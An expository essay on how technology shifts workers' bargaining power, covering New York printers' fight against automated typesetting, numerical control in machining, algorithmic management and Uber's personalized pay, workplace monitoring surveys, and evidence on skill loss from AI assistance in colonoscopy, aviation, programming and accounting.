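After the Second World War, printers faced two new ways to set type. In teletypesetting, a punched paper tape controlled the typecasting machine. News agencies sold stories already on tape, so a newspaper could print them without its own compositors retyping them. Phototypesetting then replaced metal type with photographic images, and computers made it much faster. A Linotype operator had to decide where to end each line and how to divide a word. A computer could do both, and once reporters typed their stories into it, nobody had to retype them.

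In *Adapt or Resist?*, Parker (2022) follows the ITU's New York local through these changes. The local's first tactic was to insist that its members run any new equipment. Its second was to demand rules that made the equipment uneconomical. Under a 1961 agreement, a newspaper that wanted teletypesetting had to train twice as many operators as it needed. The course lasted 70 weeks at full union pay and cost $2,000 per student.

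In December 1962 the local went on strike, partly over the use of outside tape. All of New York's daily newspapers stopped publishing for 114 days. Afterward, the publishers could use tape for only two-thirds of the material they had wanted to set that way. In 1965 the union won a veto over new automated equipment, and the publishers agreed to pay all their direct savings from outside tape into a union fund.

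The printers could also stop work without a formal strike by holding union meetings in the composing room. In the spring of 1970, these meetings took up 17 hours a day at the *New York Times*. But stopping work could hurt the printers too. In 1968 they struck the *Long Island Star-Journal*, which had said it would close unless it could automate, and the paper closed.

In 1974 the printers started another slowdown at the *Daily News*. By then the paper had phototypesetting machines that other employees could run. After 19 days it began to use them. The printers walked out, but the other unions crossed their picket line, and the *Daily News* kept publishing. The printers settled after 16 days.

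These two strikes are close to a direct test of the printers' leverage, because the same union struck in the same industry 11 years apart. In terms of the simple wage bargain, the employer's fallback changed from selling no newspapers during the first strike to publishing without the printers during the second.

The computer removed more skill than the Linotype had, but it also changed who did the work. The Linotype made typesetting faster but left it as a separate job, which printers did better than anyone else. With computers, typesetting became a by-product of writing the story. Reporters had to type anyway, so a printer who refused to type no longer delayed the work. Faster typesetting also couldn't create more work for printers if they didn't handle the extra text.

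The sociologists Michael Wallace and Arne Kalleberg linked the decline of the printing craft in the United States between 1931 and 1978 to the industry's growing use of machinery. This fits what happened in New York, but it is hard to separate a loss of skill from a loss of union control in national figures. In New York, the union kept control for years after the technology to replace its members was available.

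### Numerical control and record-playback

A machinist cuts metal parts on machine tools such as lathes and milling machines. According to Noble's essay on machine design, machinists traditionally guided the tool with cranks, levers and handles, and judged the cut by touch, sound and sight.

Engineers developed two ways to automate machining. General Electric built a record-playback system in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the system recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed numerical control for the US Air Force from 1949. This method started from a mathematical description of the part, which a programmer converted into instructions for the cutting tool without needing to touch the machine.

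The historian David Noble argued that numerical control won largely because it moved control of the work from machinists to management. His *Social Choice in Machine Design* reports that numerical control performed poorly at first and cost the military $62 million in development alone. It was also too expensive for small companies. If the cheaper method left machinists in charge of programming, the choice is hard to explain by cost. Noble's argument resembles Braverman's claim that managers separate planning from execution, but adds that the military and the universities helped shape the technology.

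However, the Air Force had a technical reason to prefer numerical control. MIT's first machines made helicopter rotor parts, which needed more precision than even skilled machinists could easily achieve (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*). A machine that replays a machinist's recorded movements can't make a cut that nobody can make by hand. The high cost also mattered less to aircraft companies, because many of their government contracts covered their costs and added a profit.

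The later history doesn't fit Noble's explanation very well either. Numerical control spread widely only after Japanese companies developed cheaper, less precise machines in the late 1960s, and microprocessors made them cheaper and more flexible in the 1970s. Japan's many small and medium-sized manufacturers wanted affordable lathes. The preferences of the US Air Force and MIT may explain which method got money in the 1950s, but not why small workshops in Japan bought numerically controlled machines.

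Managers also didn't necessarily get the control they wanted. Noble says the designers thought programming would be easy because they didn't realize how much machinists knew. A program written in an office can't anticipate every worn tool or unusually hard piece of metal, so somebody at the machine has to notice and correct the problem. Studies disagree about what happened to skill. Boustan and colleagues cite one that found machine shops replacing machinists with less-skilled machine tenders, and another that found companies asking for more skill when they hired new operators.

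Record-playback might not have protected most machinists' leverage. Suppose ten machinists in a shop all make the same part. With record-playback, one could record the making of the first part, and less-skilled workers could then load metal into the other nine machines. The machinist who made the recording might gain leverage, like the joiner in the chair workshop, but only until the employer had all the recordings it needed. So even if Noble is right about why numerical control won, the choice between the two methods may have mattered less to machinists than the decision to automate.

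### What numerical control did to jobs

Boustan and colleagues measured the effects of computerized machine tools across seven American metalworking industries from 1968 to 2007. They estimated each industry's exposure by combining its mix of machine tools in 1958 with the speed at which exports of each type of tool from Japan, Germany and Italy became computerized. Like the study of German robots, this method did not rely on domestic purchases. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, had high exposure because they relied heavily on boring and milling machines, which became computerized early. Carmakers had lower exposure.

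Those two industries differed in exposure by about 10 percentage points in 1990. An increase of that size was associated with about 9 percent higher output per worker and 11 percent fewer production jobs. Total employment also fell, but by too little to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the paper, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, had reported that total employment rose.

The economists also looked at about 700 local labor markets. Metalworking jobs disappeared faster in the more exposed places, but employment grew in other kinds of manufacturing and, for men, in trade. Total employment there hardly changed. People in exposed industries also became more likely to go back to school. The other jobs and schooling seem to have limited the damage to these workers' outside options, although the study did not measure how well the new jobs paid.

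The same 10-point increase in exposure was associated with about 15 percent fewer jobs for non-union workers but had no clear effect for union members. Union jobs also did better than non-union jobs in every alternative version of the analysis, including one that left out the heavily unionized car industry.

Unionized companies may have bought the machines more slowly, or they may have bought them and kept their workers. Boustan and colleagues can't tell which, but they suspect the second. When General Motors planned to install computerized machine tools at its factory in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees and didn't oppose the machines.

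This is evidence that organization protected jobs, which is not quite the same as bargaining power. The study counts union members in whole industries and doesn't follow individual machinists, so it can't show whether those who kept their jobs also kept their pay or control over the work. Workers' share of the industries' output fell as exposure rose, but that result disappears when the economists adjust for imports or for changes in the workforce.

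### Craft unions and industrial unions

The printers in New York fought automation for 25 years, while the union at Linden accepted it in return for compensation. Parker thinks the difference depends on how many occupations a union represents. A craft union organizes one occupation, while an industrial union organizes all the workers in an industry.

Suppose a machine threatens 100 typesetters. If they belong to an industrial union with 1,000 members, a strike against the machine costs all 1,000 their wages, and 900 of them would be protecting somebody else's job. Some of the 900 might gain from the machine if it made the company more profitable. If the typesetters have their own union, every member has a reason to strike. Union leaders who want to stay in office will therefore tend to accept the machine in the industrial union and oppose it in the typesetters' union.

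Parker tests this by comparing the New York printers with the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, and its industrial unions between 1954 and 1969. The federation's leaders publicly welcomed automation. They asked for retraining, severance pay and early retirement for the workers it would hurt, and wanted companies to shrink their workforces by not replacing people who left. The New York printers voted 2,003 to 47 to authorize the 1962 strike. A year earlier, a contract that allowed some automation had passed by only 3,798 of their votes to 3,548.

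The comparison is suggestive, but the cases also differ in that one is a national federation that made policy statements and the other is a local union that bargained over particular machines. The federation's archives don't directly show that pressure from its members led it to accept automation.

Barnett's earlier cases don't follow the pattern neatly. The bottle blowers' union accepted the first semi-automatic bottle machines, while a rival glassworkers' union opposed them, though both represented narrow crafts. The ITU accepted the Linotype even though the machine threatened its own compositors. Parker's theory allows for this if most members expect to keep their jobs, and the compositors had reason to expect that once they learned the machine. So a union's structure may matter mainly when a machine is likely to eliminate most of an occupation.

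Parker explains why unions resist but not whether resistance works. When the glassworkers and stonecutters tried to keep machines out, employers moved the work to non-union plants or hired non-union workers. The New York printers held out much longer. A newspaper that misses a day can't sell that day's edition later, and in the 1960s a New York daily couldn't easily move its production out of the city.

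### When organization makes up for lost skill

Workers can lose much of their skill without losing their leverage if the employer still can't produce anything while they refuse to work. Employers could have replaced the minders or the Linotype operators one at a time, but they could hardly have replaced them all at once. Organization gives workers much less leverage when a machine needs almost no attention, as in bottle-making, or when people outside the union can do the work as part of their own jobs, as at the *Daily News*.

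Support from other unions can partly make up for this. Stone-planing machines helped push about half of America's stonecutters out of their trade in the early twentieth century, but the wages of those who remained held up fairly well. Barnett attributes this partly to the other building unions, which helped the stonecutters enforce their rates. In 1974, by contrast, the other newspaper unions crossed the printers' picket line, and the printers could no longer stop the presses.

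Growing demand also helps, because displaced workers can find other jobs in the trade. According to *Technological Change and the 1852 Lockout in the British Engineering Industry*, earlier machine tools didn't immediately weaken the bargaining position of skilled men in British engineering during booms. In the slump after 1847, those men had to compete with lower-paid, quickly trained workers for a shrinking number of jobs. Their union lost the lockout of 1852.

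These conditions are mostly outside a union's control. Barnett concluded that the unions he studied had been much better at protecting the pay of the remaining hand workers than at preventing job losses, which depended mainly on the machine and the market. The results for numerically controlled machines are more encouraging, because union members seem to have kept their jobs too. But nearly half of metalworkers belonged to a union when those machines began to spread, and other manufacturers were hiring.

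A union that expects to lose its leverage can still trade it for concessions while employers are willing to make them. The New York printers had prevented automation for so long that the publishers offered a lot to end the dispute, even after the *Daily News* had shown that it could publish without the printers. The 1974 contract gave the publishers complete freedom to automate. In return, every regular printer and substitute got a job for life, and those who chose to retire early could get up to $15,000. About 96 percent of those who voted accepted the contract. Some recent union contracts on AI also trade acceptance of the technology for protection.

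The guarantee covered only people who already worked at the newspapers. The newspapers had little reason to hire new printers, so the New York local shrank as its members retired. The ITU disbanded in 1986, and its remaining locals joined the Communications Workers of America.

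## Software that assigns, monitors and prices work

The New York printers lost most of their leverage once other people could set type. An employer can also weaken workers' bargaining position by automating part of their supervisor's job, even if none of their own tasks are automated. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or price work. An Uber driver still drives the car, but software assigns the passenger and sets the pay.

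### A courier and an app

Suppose a delivery company has ten couriers and a dispatcher, and pays $6 per delivery. An experienced courier knows which restaurants are always late and which apartment buildings have a back entrance. She makes four deliveries an hour, while a newcomer makes three. If she quits, the company loses a quarter of her output until her replacement learns the city.

Then the company replaces the dispatcher with an app. The app records where the couriers go and how long everything takes, so after a few months the company knows most of what its best couriers know. Taylor wanted managers to collect this kind of knowledge, but the app collects it automatically as the couriers work. If the app's directions let a newcomer make nearly four deliveries an hour in the first week, the company loses little when an experienced courier quits, which improves its fallback in the simple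 wage bargain.

The app also chooses the route and the order of the deliveries, which deskills the job because planning a round was part of the skill. This makes protest harder, since couriers who plan their own rounds can slow down without anybody noticing.

The company can now see how hard each courier works, so it has less reason to pay an efficiency wage like the night guard's. (The same records could help a fast courier prove that she deserves a raise.)

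Next, the company drops the flat rate and makes each courier a separate offer for each delivery. The cotton spinners' union could defend its wage lists because every member could check the price. Couriers who see only their own offers can't easily tell whether the company is paying them less than their colleagues, and they have no common rate to defend.

These offers also let the company estimate the least that each courier will accept. The wage formula treats the worker's fallback as known, but an employer usually has to guess it. That uncertainty protects workers, because an employer who wants to be sure of filling a job has to offer enough to attract people with good alternatives, and everybody else then gets more than their minimum. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, a European Commission web page, lists this kind of information gap between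 employers and employees among the ways such tools weaken workers' bargaining power.

### Finding the lowest acceptable pay

*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala 2026) models how a company could use drivers' past choices to learn the least each will accept for a trip. Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a trip. Eighty percent of drivers would do it for $8, and the rest want at least $12, but Uber doesn't know who is who. If it offers everybody $12, they all accept and it keeps $8 per trip. If it offers everybody $8, it keeps $12, but only on the 80 percent of offers that drivers accept, for an average of $9.60 per offer.

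When the same drivers come back for a second trip, Uber can base its second offer on how they responded to the first. It would like to offer $8 to everyone who accepted and $12 to everyone who refused. But a driver who would work for $8 may anticipate this and refuse the first offer to get an extra $4 on the second trip. If drivers value money from the next trip half as much as money now, that $4 is worth $2 to them, so Uber has to make the first offer $10 to get the drivers who would work for $8 to accept. On the second trip, Uber pays every driver exactly their minimum.

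Drivers who think only about the current trip do worse, because Uber can offer them $8 from the start. In either case, drivers who would have worked for $8 lose the most, because the company can now tell them apart from the others.

### Uber's new pay system

Until 2022 Uber paid its American drivers from a rate card, with fixed amounts per mile and per minute. That year it began using an algorithm to calculate offers, starting in six states in March and adding 25 more in September. Kala compared drivers' trips before and after the switch with trips in 15 states that kept the rate card. The data cover 1.9 million trips by 647 drivers between 2021 and mid-2025, and the comparison adjusts for the length, time and place of each trip.

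| Per trip | Average in the data | Estimated effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's base pay | $16.22 | −$1.00 |
| Passenger's fare | $25.74 | −$2.88 |
| Driver's wait between trips | 17.4 minutes | −1.6 minutes |

The $1 loss is for a driver who rejects 26 percent of offers, the average rate. As the model predicts, the loss was larger for a driver who accepted every offer (about $1.27 per trip) and smaller for one who rejected half (about 73 cents).

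Shorter waits could have made up for much of the loss. An average trip and its wait take about 34 minutes and earn the driver about $28.90 an hour. With $1 less pay and 1.6 minutes less waiting per trip, that falls to about $28.50. However, drivers would have had to fill the saved time with extra trips, which use fuel. Kala's unadjusted figures look worse for drivers, with hourly earnings falling at first and then leveling off in the places that switched, while they kept rising elsewhere.

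Fares seem to have fallen by more than drivers' pay. If both estimates are right, passengers would have gained more than drivers lost. Uber would have kept less of the money from each trip, though it may have profited from an increase in trips.

The size of the pay loss is uncertain. When Kala estimated a single average effect for all drivers, it was 76 cents and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second method gave 69 cents. (The paper's conclusion gives $2.41, which none of its reported estimates match.)

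Choosy drivers may also have lost less for a simpler reason. Under the rate card, drivers had to accept a trip before they could see the fare or the destination. The new system showed them both in advance, so they could turn down badly paid trips for the first time. Drivers who did so would earn more per trip even if Uber made everybody the same offers. The data can't rule this out, because they include only trips that drivers accepted. They also contain just one rejection rate per driver, from the driver's latest three months of work. When Kala replaced that rate with an estimate of how choosy each driver would have been without the switch, the difference between choosy and other drivers was no longer statistically significant.

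A better test would show several drivers the same trip at the same time. *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages through ‘surveillance pay’*, by Veena Dubal and Wilneida Negrón for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, describes an informal version in which seven Uber drivers in one room got different offers for the same work. That suggests the offers were personalized, but it doesn't show that they followed the minimum each driver would accept.

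*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) also studied Uber's algorithmic pay, in Britain, and according to Kala it found that drivers earned less under it. So there is reasonable evidence that algorithmic pay left drivers with less per trip, but only suggestive evidence that Uber learns what each driver will accept.

### Lower pay under an AI manager

Badly paid workers may get angry and quit or stop trying, which gives them a little leverage even without a union. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people react less strongly to low pay when their manager is a machine.

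In one experiment, researchers recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft and paid them to make an iron pickaxe in the game three times. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the player nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Some players had a human manager and others had one of two AI managers. A fourth group had a human manager who saw an AI's recommendation first.

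| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Players' motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI advice | 26 cents | No clear change |
| AI using rules from people | 18 cents | No clear change |
| AI trained on ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 percent less than the human managers did, mainly because it rated almost everybody as intermediate, whereas the human managers gave the top rating 46 percent of the time. Yet on average, its players considered their ratings just as fair as players with a human manager did. Players with a human manager felt unfairly treated when they got a lower rating than they had given themselves. That reaction was much weaker under the rule-based AI, perhaps because people don't take a machine's judgment as a personal insult. The reaction returned when a human gave the rating on the AI's advice.

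But nobody in this experiment took a pay cut. Each player had one type of manager throughout and couldn't talk to the other players, so they couldn't know that others were earning 29 cents. A driver whose pay drops from one month to the next can see the difference. The job also lasted about 40 minutes, and nobody relied on it for a living.

The finding on motivation is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The estimated drop under the rule-based AI was half the drop under the harsher AI, and its margin of error includes both no drop and a drop as large as the harsher AI's. The experiment does show that people can find low pay acceptable when software sets it and they have nothing to compare it with. Apps that make individual offers create much the same situation.

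### How common the tools are

The most detailed figures come from AIM-WORK, a European Commission telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, carried out in late 2024 and early 2025. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, report how many workers said that software did each of the following:

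| What the software does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Sets their shifts or hours | 24% |
| Assigns their tasks | 21% |
| Awards points or prizes for performance | 13% |
| Ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions they have to follow | 10% |
| Can cancel their shifts if their rating is too low | 7% |
| Sets the speed of their work | 5% |
| Uses customer ratings to assign their work | 4% |

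Monitoring is more common. Employers digitally record the working hours of 37 percent of workers, and 14 percent work under cameras. About 2 percent of workers face all the main kinds of monitoring and algorithmic management at once, and 39 percent face none. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports on a European survey in which three-quarters of freelancers who find work through online platforms said they were under constant time tracking, and half said the platform monitored their screens.

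Employers report much higher figures than workers do. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey of more than 6,000 managers. Ninety percent of those in the United States said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. The OECD counted a firm if it used any of 15 tools, including software that only records working time, even if the tool affected few employees. AIM-WORK asked workers about their own jobs and counted monitoring separately. So most large firms could use these tools even if most workers never receive instructions through them.

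### Effects on working conditions

In the AIM-WORK data, workers under more kinds of algorithmic management reported slightly less autonomy. The correlation was −0.05, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in reported autonomy. The correlation with stress was even weaker.

That measure treats an app that plans next week's shifts the same as one that sets the pace of every task, so it could easily hide harm. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) looked at each practice separately and found that algorithmic management was generally associated with less autonomy, fewer chances to take breaks and more stress. The links were strongest where software controlled how and how fast people did their tasks.

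The effects also depend on where people work. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that job quality suffered almost entirely in the EU's central and eastern members, with little effect further west. They think labor market institutions explain the difference. This resembles the German robot study, where employers' power grew only where union coverage was low. But the two halves of Europe also differ in many other ways, including the kinds of jobs people do.

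Surveys of stress and autonomy don't measure bargaining power, but interviews can at least show some of the steps by which workers might lose it. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Cox and Oosterwijk, 2024) draws on 47 interviews in Norway, Sweden and Finland. In Swedish warehouses, workers had headsets that read out which item to collect next. These could help newcomers who don't know the building, which would make experienced staff easier to replace. In Norwegian finance and Swedish retail, the tracking of individual performance led workers to compete with each other and weakened their solidarity, much as separate pay offers might among couriers. The study relied on trade unionists and workers with union ties, who may have been more critical than other employees. It also found some workplaces where the technology had helped.

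Tighter monitoring may also make people work harder for the same pay. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, surveyed 1,273 American workers, 37 percent of whom said their employer regularly monitored their productivity electronically. Workers who were monitored more intensely were more likely to report anxiety, injuries and pressure to work faster than was safe. Studies of individual employers have found similar problems, most famously at Amazon's warehouses. But the correlation may arise partly because employers monitor dangerous, fast-paced jobs more closely.

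### Software that calculates pay

The use of algorithms to set pay may be spreading beyond apps like Uber. Dubal and Negrón screened 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers and judged 20 highly likely to offer products that use monitoring data to set pay. Five of the 20 made software for customer service and four for health care. Nine sold tools for many industries.

Sixteen of the 20 linked their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Some products could change an individual's pay in real time, while others shaped pay bands and bonuses for a whole workforce. Most did not show workers the data or the reasoning behind their pay.

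Dubal and Negrón inferred all this from the products' features, so it shows what employers could buy, but not how many of them use the software to set pay or whether anybody earns less as a result. A pay band that changes once a year is also much less like Uber's system than a wage that changes with every task. Dubal and Negrón want lawmakers to ban both uses of real-time data.

### What the tools offer

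Employers have ordinary reasons to buy this software. In the OECD survey, 60 percent of managers who used it said it improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information and letting them decide faster. The OECD thinks workers may benefit too, if the software treats them more consistently than a supervisor who favors some of them would. American managers tended to believe the tools reduced bias, but managers in Europe and Japan more often thought they had no effect or increased it.

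Software can apply a rule consistently and still treat workers unfairly. Dubal and Negrón cite a company whose cameras marked down its delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost their bonuses as a result. In the OECD survey, 27 percent of managers said they couldn't follow the software's logic, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

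Better matching is easier to demonstrate. Kala's estimates of shorter waits and lower fares suggest that Uber's new system wasted less of drivers' time and saved passengers money. Kala also found that new drivers who rejected more offers joined after the switch, perhaps because individual offers attracted people for whom the rate card's pay had been too low.

Easy entry lets someone who has just lost a factory job start driving within days. This improves their fallback and may help factory workers who are still bargaining with their employer, but it also makes existing drivers easier to replace.

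### How workers push back

Kala's model implies that drivers can raise their later pay by rejecting some offers they would have been happy to take. A driver who does this alone may lose the trip to someone else, so it works better if many drivers do it. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps at the same time. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised the price, and the drivers then logged back in. They could organize this because they were all waiting in the same parking lot.

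Workers can also pool their data. When the grocery delivery company Shipt changed its pay formula, its workers compared their earnings, and the campaign group Coworker.org reported in 2020 that the new formula had cut pay for 40 percent of them. Kala's data also came from drivers who shared their records with researchers. Legal rights to an explanation seem to have helped less. Some European workers have used data protection law to find out how a platform calculates their pay, but Dubal and Negrón report that the systems change too often for the answers to help much.

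Employers take resistance into account. In every country the OECD surveyed except the United States, staff opposition was the second most common reason managers gave for not having these tools, after cost.

Unions can negotiate limits in advance. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Thirty-eight percent said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or monitoring. The most common clause, reported by 23 percent, was a right to be notified before the employer introduces a new tool. Only 12 percent reported a right to correct the data.

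Another 42 percent didn't know whether their contract had such a clause, so the true share could be much higher than 38 percent, though a clause probably doesn't protect members very well if they don't know it exists.

A right to be notified gives a union the chance to object before the software is in place, but it doesn't stop an employer from using the software or change what either side can fall back on if talks fail. Members who reported such a right were more likely to feel they had a say over technology at work. Members whose union had prepared to strike during the last negotiations were about 7 percentage points more likely to report some kind of clause. That could be because those unions were better organized in general, or because employers concede even fairly modest rights more readily when workers can stop work.

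## Losing the ability to do the work unaided

A courier who follows an app's directions all day may slowly forget the streets she used to know. Her employer has no reason to mind as long as the app works. But if a rival company without such an app would have paid for her knowledge of the city, she has lost a good alternative to her current job. Skill atrophy can therefore weaken her bargaining power even if her job never changes.

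In the simple wage bargain, the worker could get 40 elsewhere and earned 60. If the worker forgets how to work without the employer's tool and the best outside offer drops to 30, the wage falls to 55. But if the tool also raises output from 100 to 120, the wage rises to 65, even though the best outside offer is still 30. If every other employer supplies the same tool, the outside offer may not fall at all.

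People who warn about AI and lost skills often mix up experts getting rusty, beginners never learning, and skills going out of use. Each affects bargaining power differently.

### Experts who get rusty

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how 19 very experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

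The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come or how long the doctors had spent looking.

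Randomized trials had found that AI assistance raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of the colonoscopies they did with it, a lower share than without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but it may be a sign that the patients or working conditions had changed. Most of the drop in unaided detection came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose combined rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent.

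Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, their performance might recover once the software was permanently removed.

A Norwegian trial tested this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

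| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly worse after using AI than before. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software hadn't improved these doctors' results, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had another year or more of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

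Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese center, also found no decline in unaided detection, and the better doctors kept improving. The research team included developers of the software. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and cancers more often without AI than with it. If the software draws attention to trivial growths, the usual detection rate may be a poor measure of doctors' skill at finding dangerous ones.

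The Polish result therefore looks more like a lapse of attention, or the effect of a busy winter, than a lasting loss of skill. Some specialists do feel they are losing skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 people who plan or manage radiation treatment for cancer. AI made the planning 15 percent faster, but after a few months some of them said their intuition was "rusting" and they approved plans too quickly. These are impressions, which can overstate or understate the loss.

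Airline pilots have had this problem for much longer. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off parts of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or working out what to do next. This is worrying because AI mostly takes over mental tasks.

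Pilots have kept a lot of leverage. In 2023 Delta's pilots won raises of 34 percent over about four years. Airlines need two qualified pilots in the cockpit of every airliner, pilots take years to train, and most pilots at large American airlines belong to a union. These conditions hold even if pilots have become worse at flying without automation.

### Beginners who never learn

A person who never learns a skill cannot fall back on it when the tool is gone. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. All of them could search the web, and half also had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. They all then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

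*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article about the experiment, reports that the programmers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and probably learned by fixing them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

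The results varied a lot with how people used the AI:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
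| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were beginners only in a narrow sense. They had about half an hour for the tasks, instructions to work as fast as possible and a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn a library they might never use again. On the other hand, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a chat model now well out of date. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less human participation, to harm learning more.

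Other experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a reading test with 168 participants. People who had just lost their AI assistant solved fewer of the last three problems than people who never had one (76 percent versus 89 percent), and they skipped more problems. Annoyance at losing the tool could explain some of this. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

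If beginners throughout an occupation stop learning its skills, older workers can gain leverage while younger ones lose it. A junior programmer who can only pass requests to an AI is easy to replace with another who can do the same. Senior programmers who can find the AI's mistakes become scarcer every year as their colleagues retire, much like the older teamsters whose trade no longer attracted young people. Their scarcity gives them leverage only while employers still need somebody to find the mistakes.

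Employers also have to tell workers who can do the work unaided from those who can't, which is difficult when both hand in the same AI-assisted work. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site, and checked who later qualified for two major contests that ban AI. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds select people who used AI to support their practice and exclude those who used it to avoid practicing. An employer could set similar tests, but a contest rewards unaided skill because it bans AI, and most employers would be happy for whoever passes to use it.

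### Skills that nobody needs

Losing some skills does little harm. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive quoted in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), used to worry that young doctors who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

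This is one surgeon's recollection, and "many" leaves some patients who still need the old operation. But it shows why counting forgotten skills can exaggerate the harm. If no employer needs a skill, forgetting it doesn't weaken the worker's bargaining position. The damage to the worker's pay, if there was any, came earlier, when the new technology made the skill unnecessary. London's taxi drivers, for example, still know the streets, but that knowledge has still lost value.

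It is hard to predict which skills will still be needed. For example, a hospital that stops teaching open surgery too early discovers the mistake only when a patient needs that surgery.

### Going back to human labor

Organizations can lose skills too. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), the researchers' later work on an accounting firm, describes how such a loss can reinforce itself. As people rely more on the software, they pay less attention to what it does, which makes them rely on it even more.

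Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble. He may have been right about the benefits, since ten years of cheaper bookkeeping could easily be worth a few bad months. The automation was also reversible because the accountants could relearn the work, but nobody had planned for what that would take.

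Losing the ability to do the work unaided affects who has leverage. While a firm's accountants can still do the work by hand, the firm can threaten to drop the software if the vendor raises its price. Once they have forgotten how, the accountants are no longer an alternative to the software, so the threat isn't credible and the vendor gains leverage over the firm.

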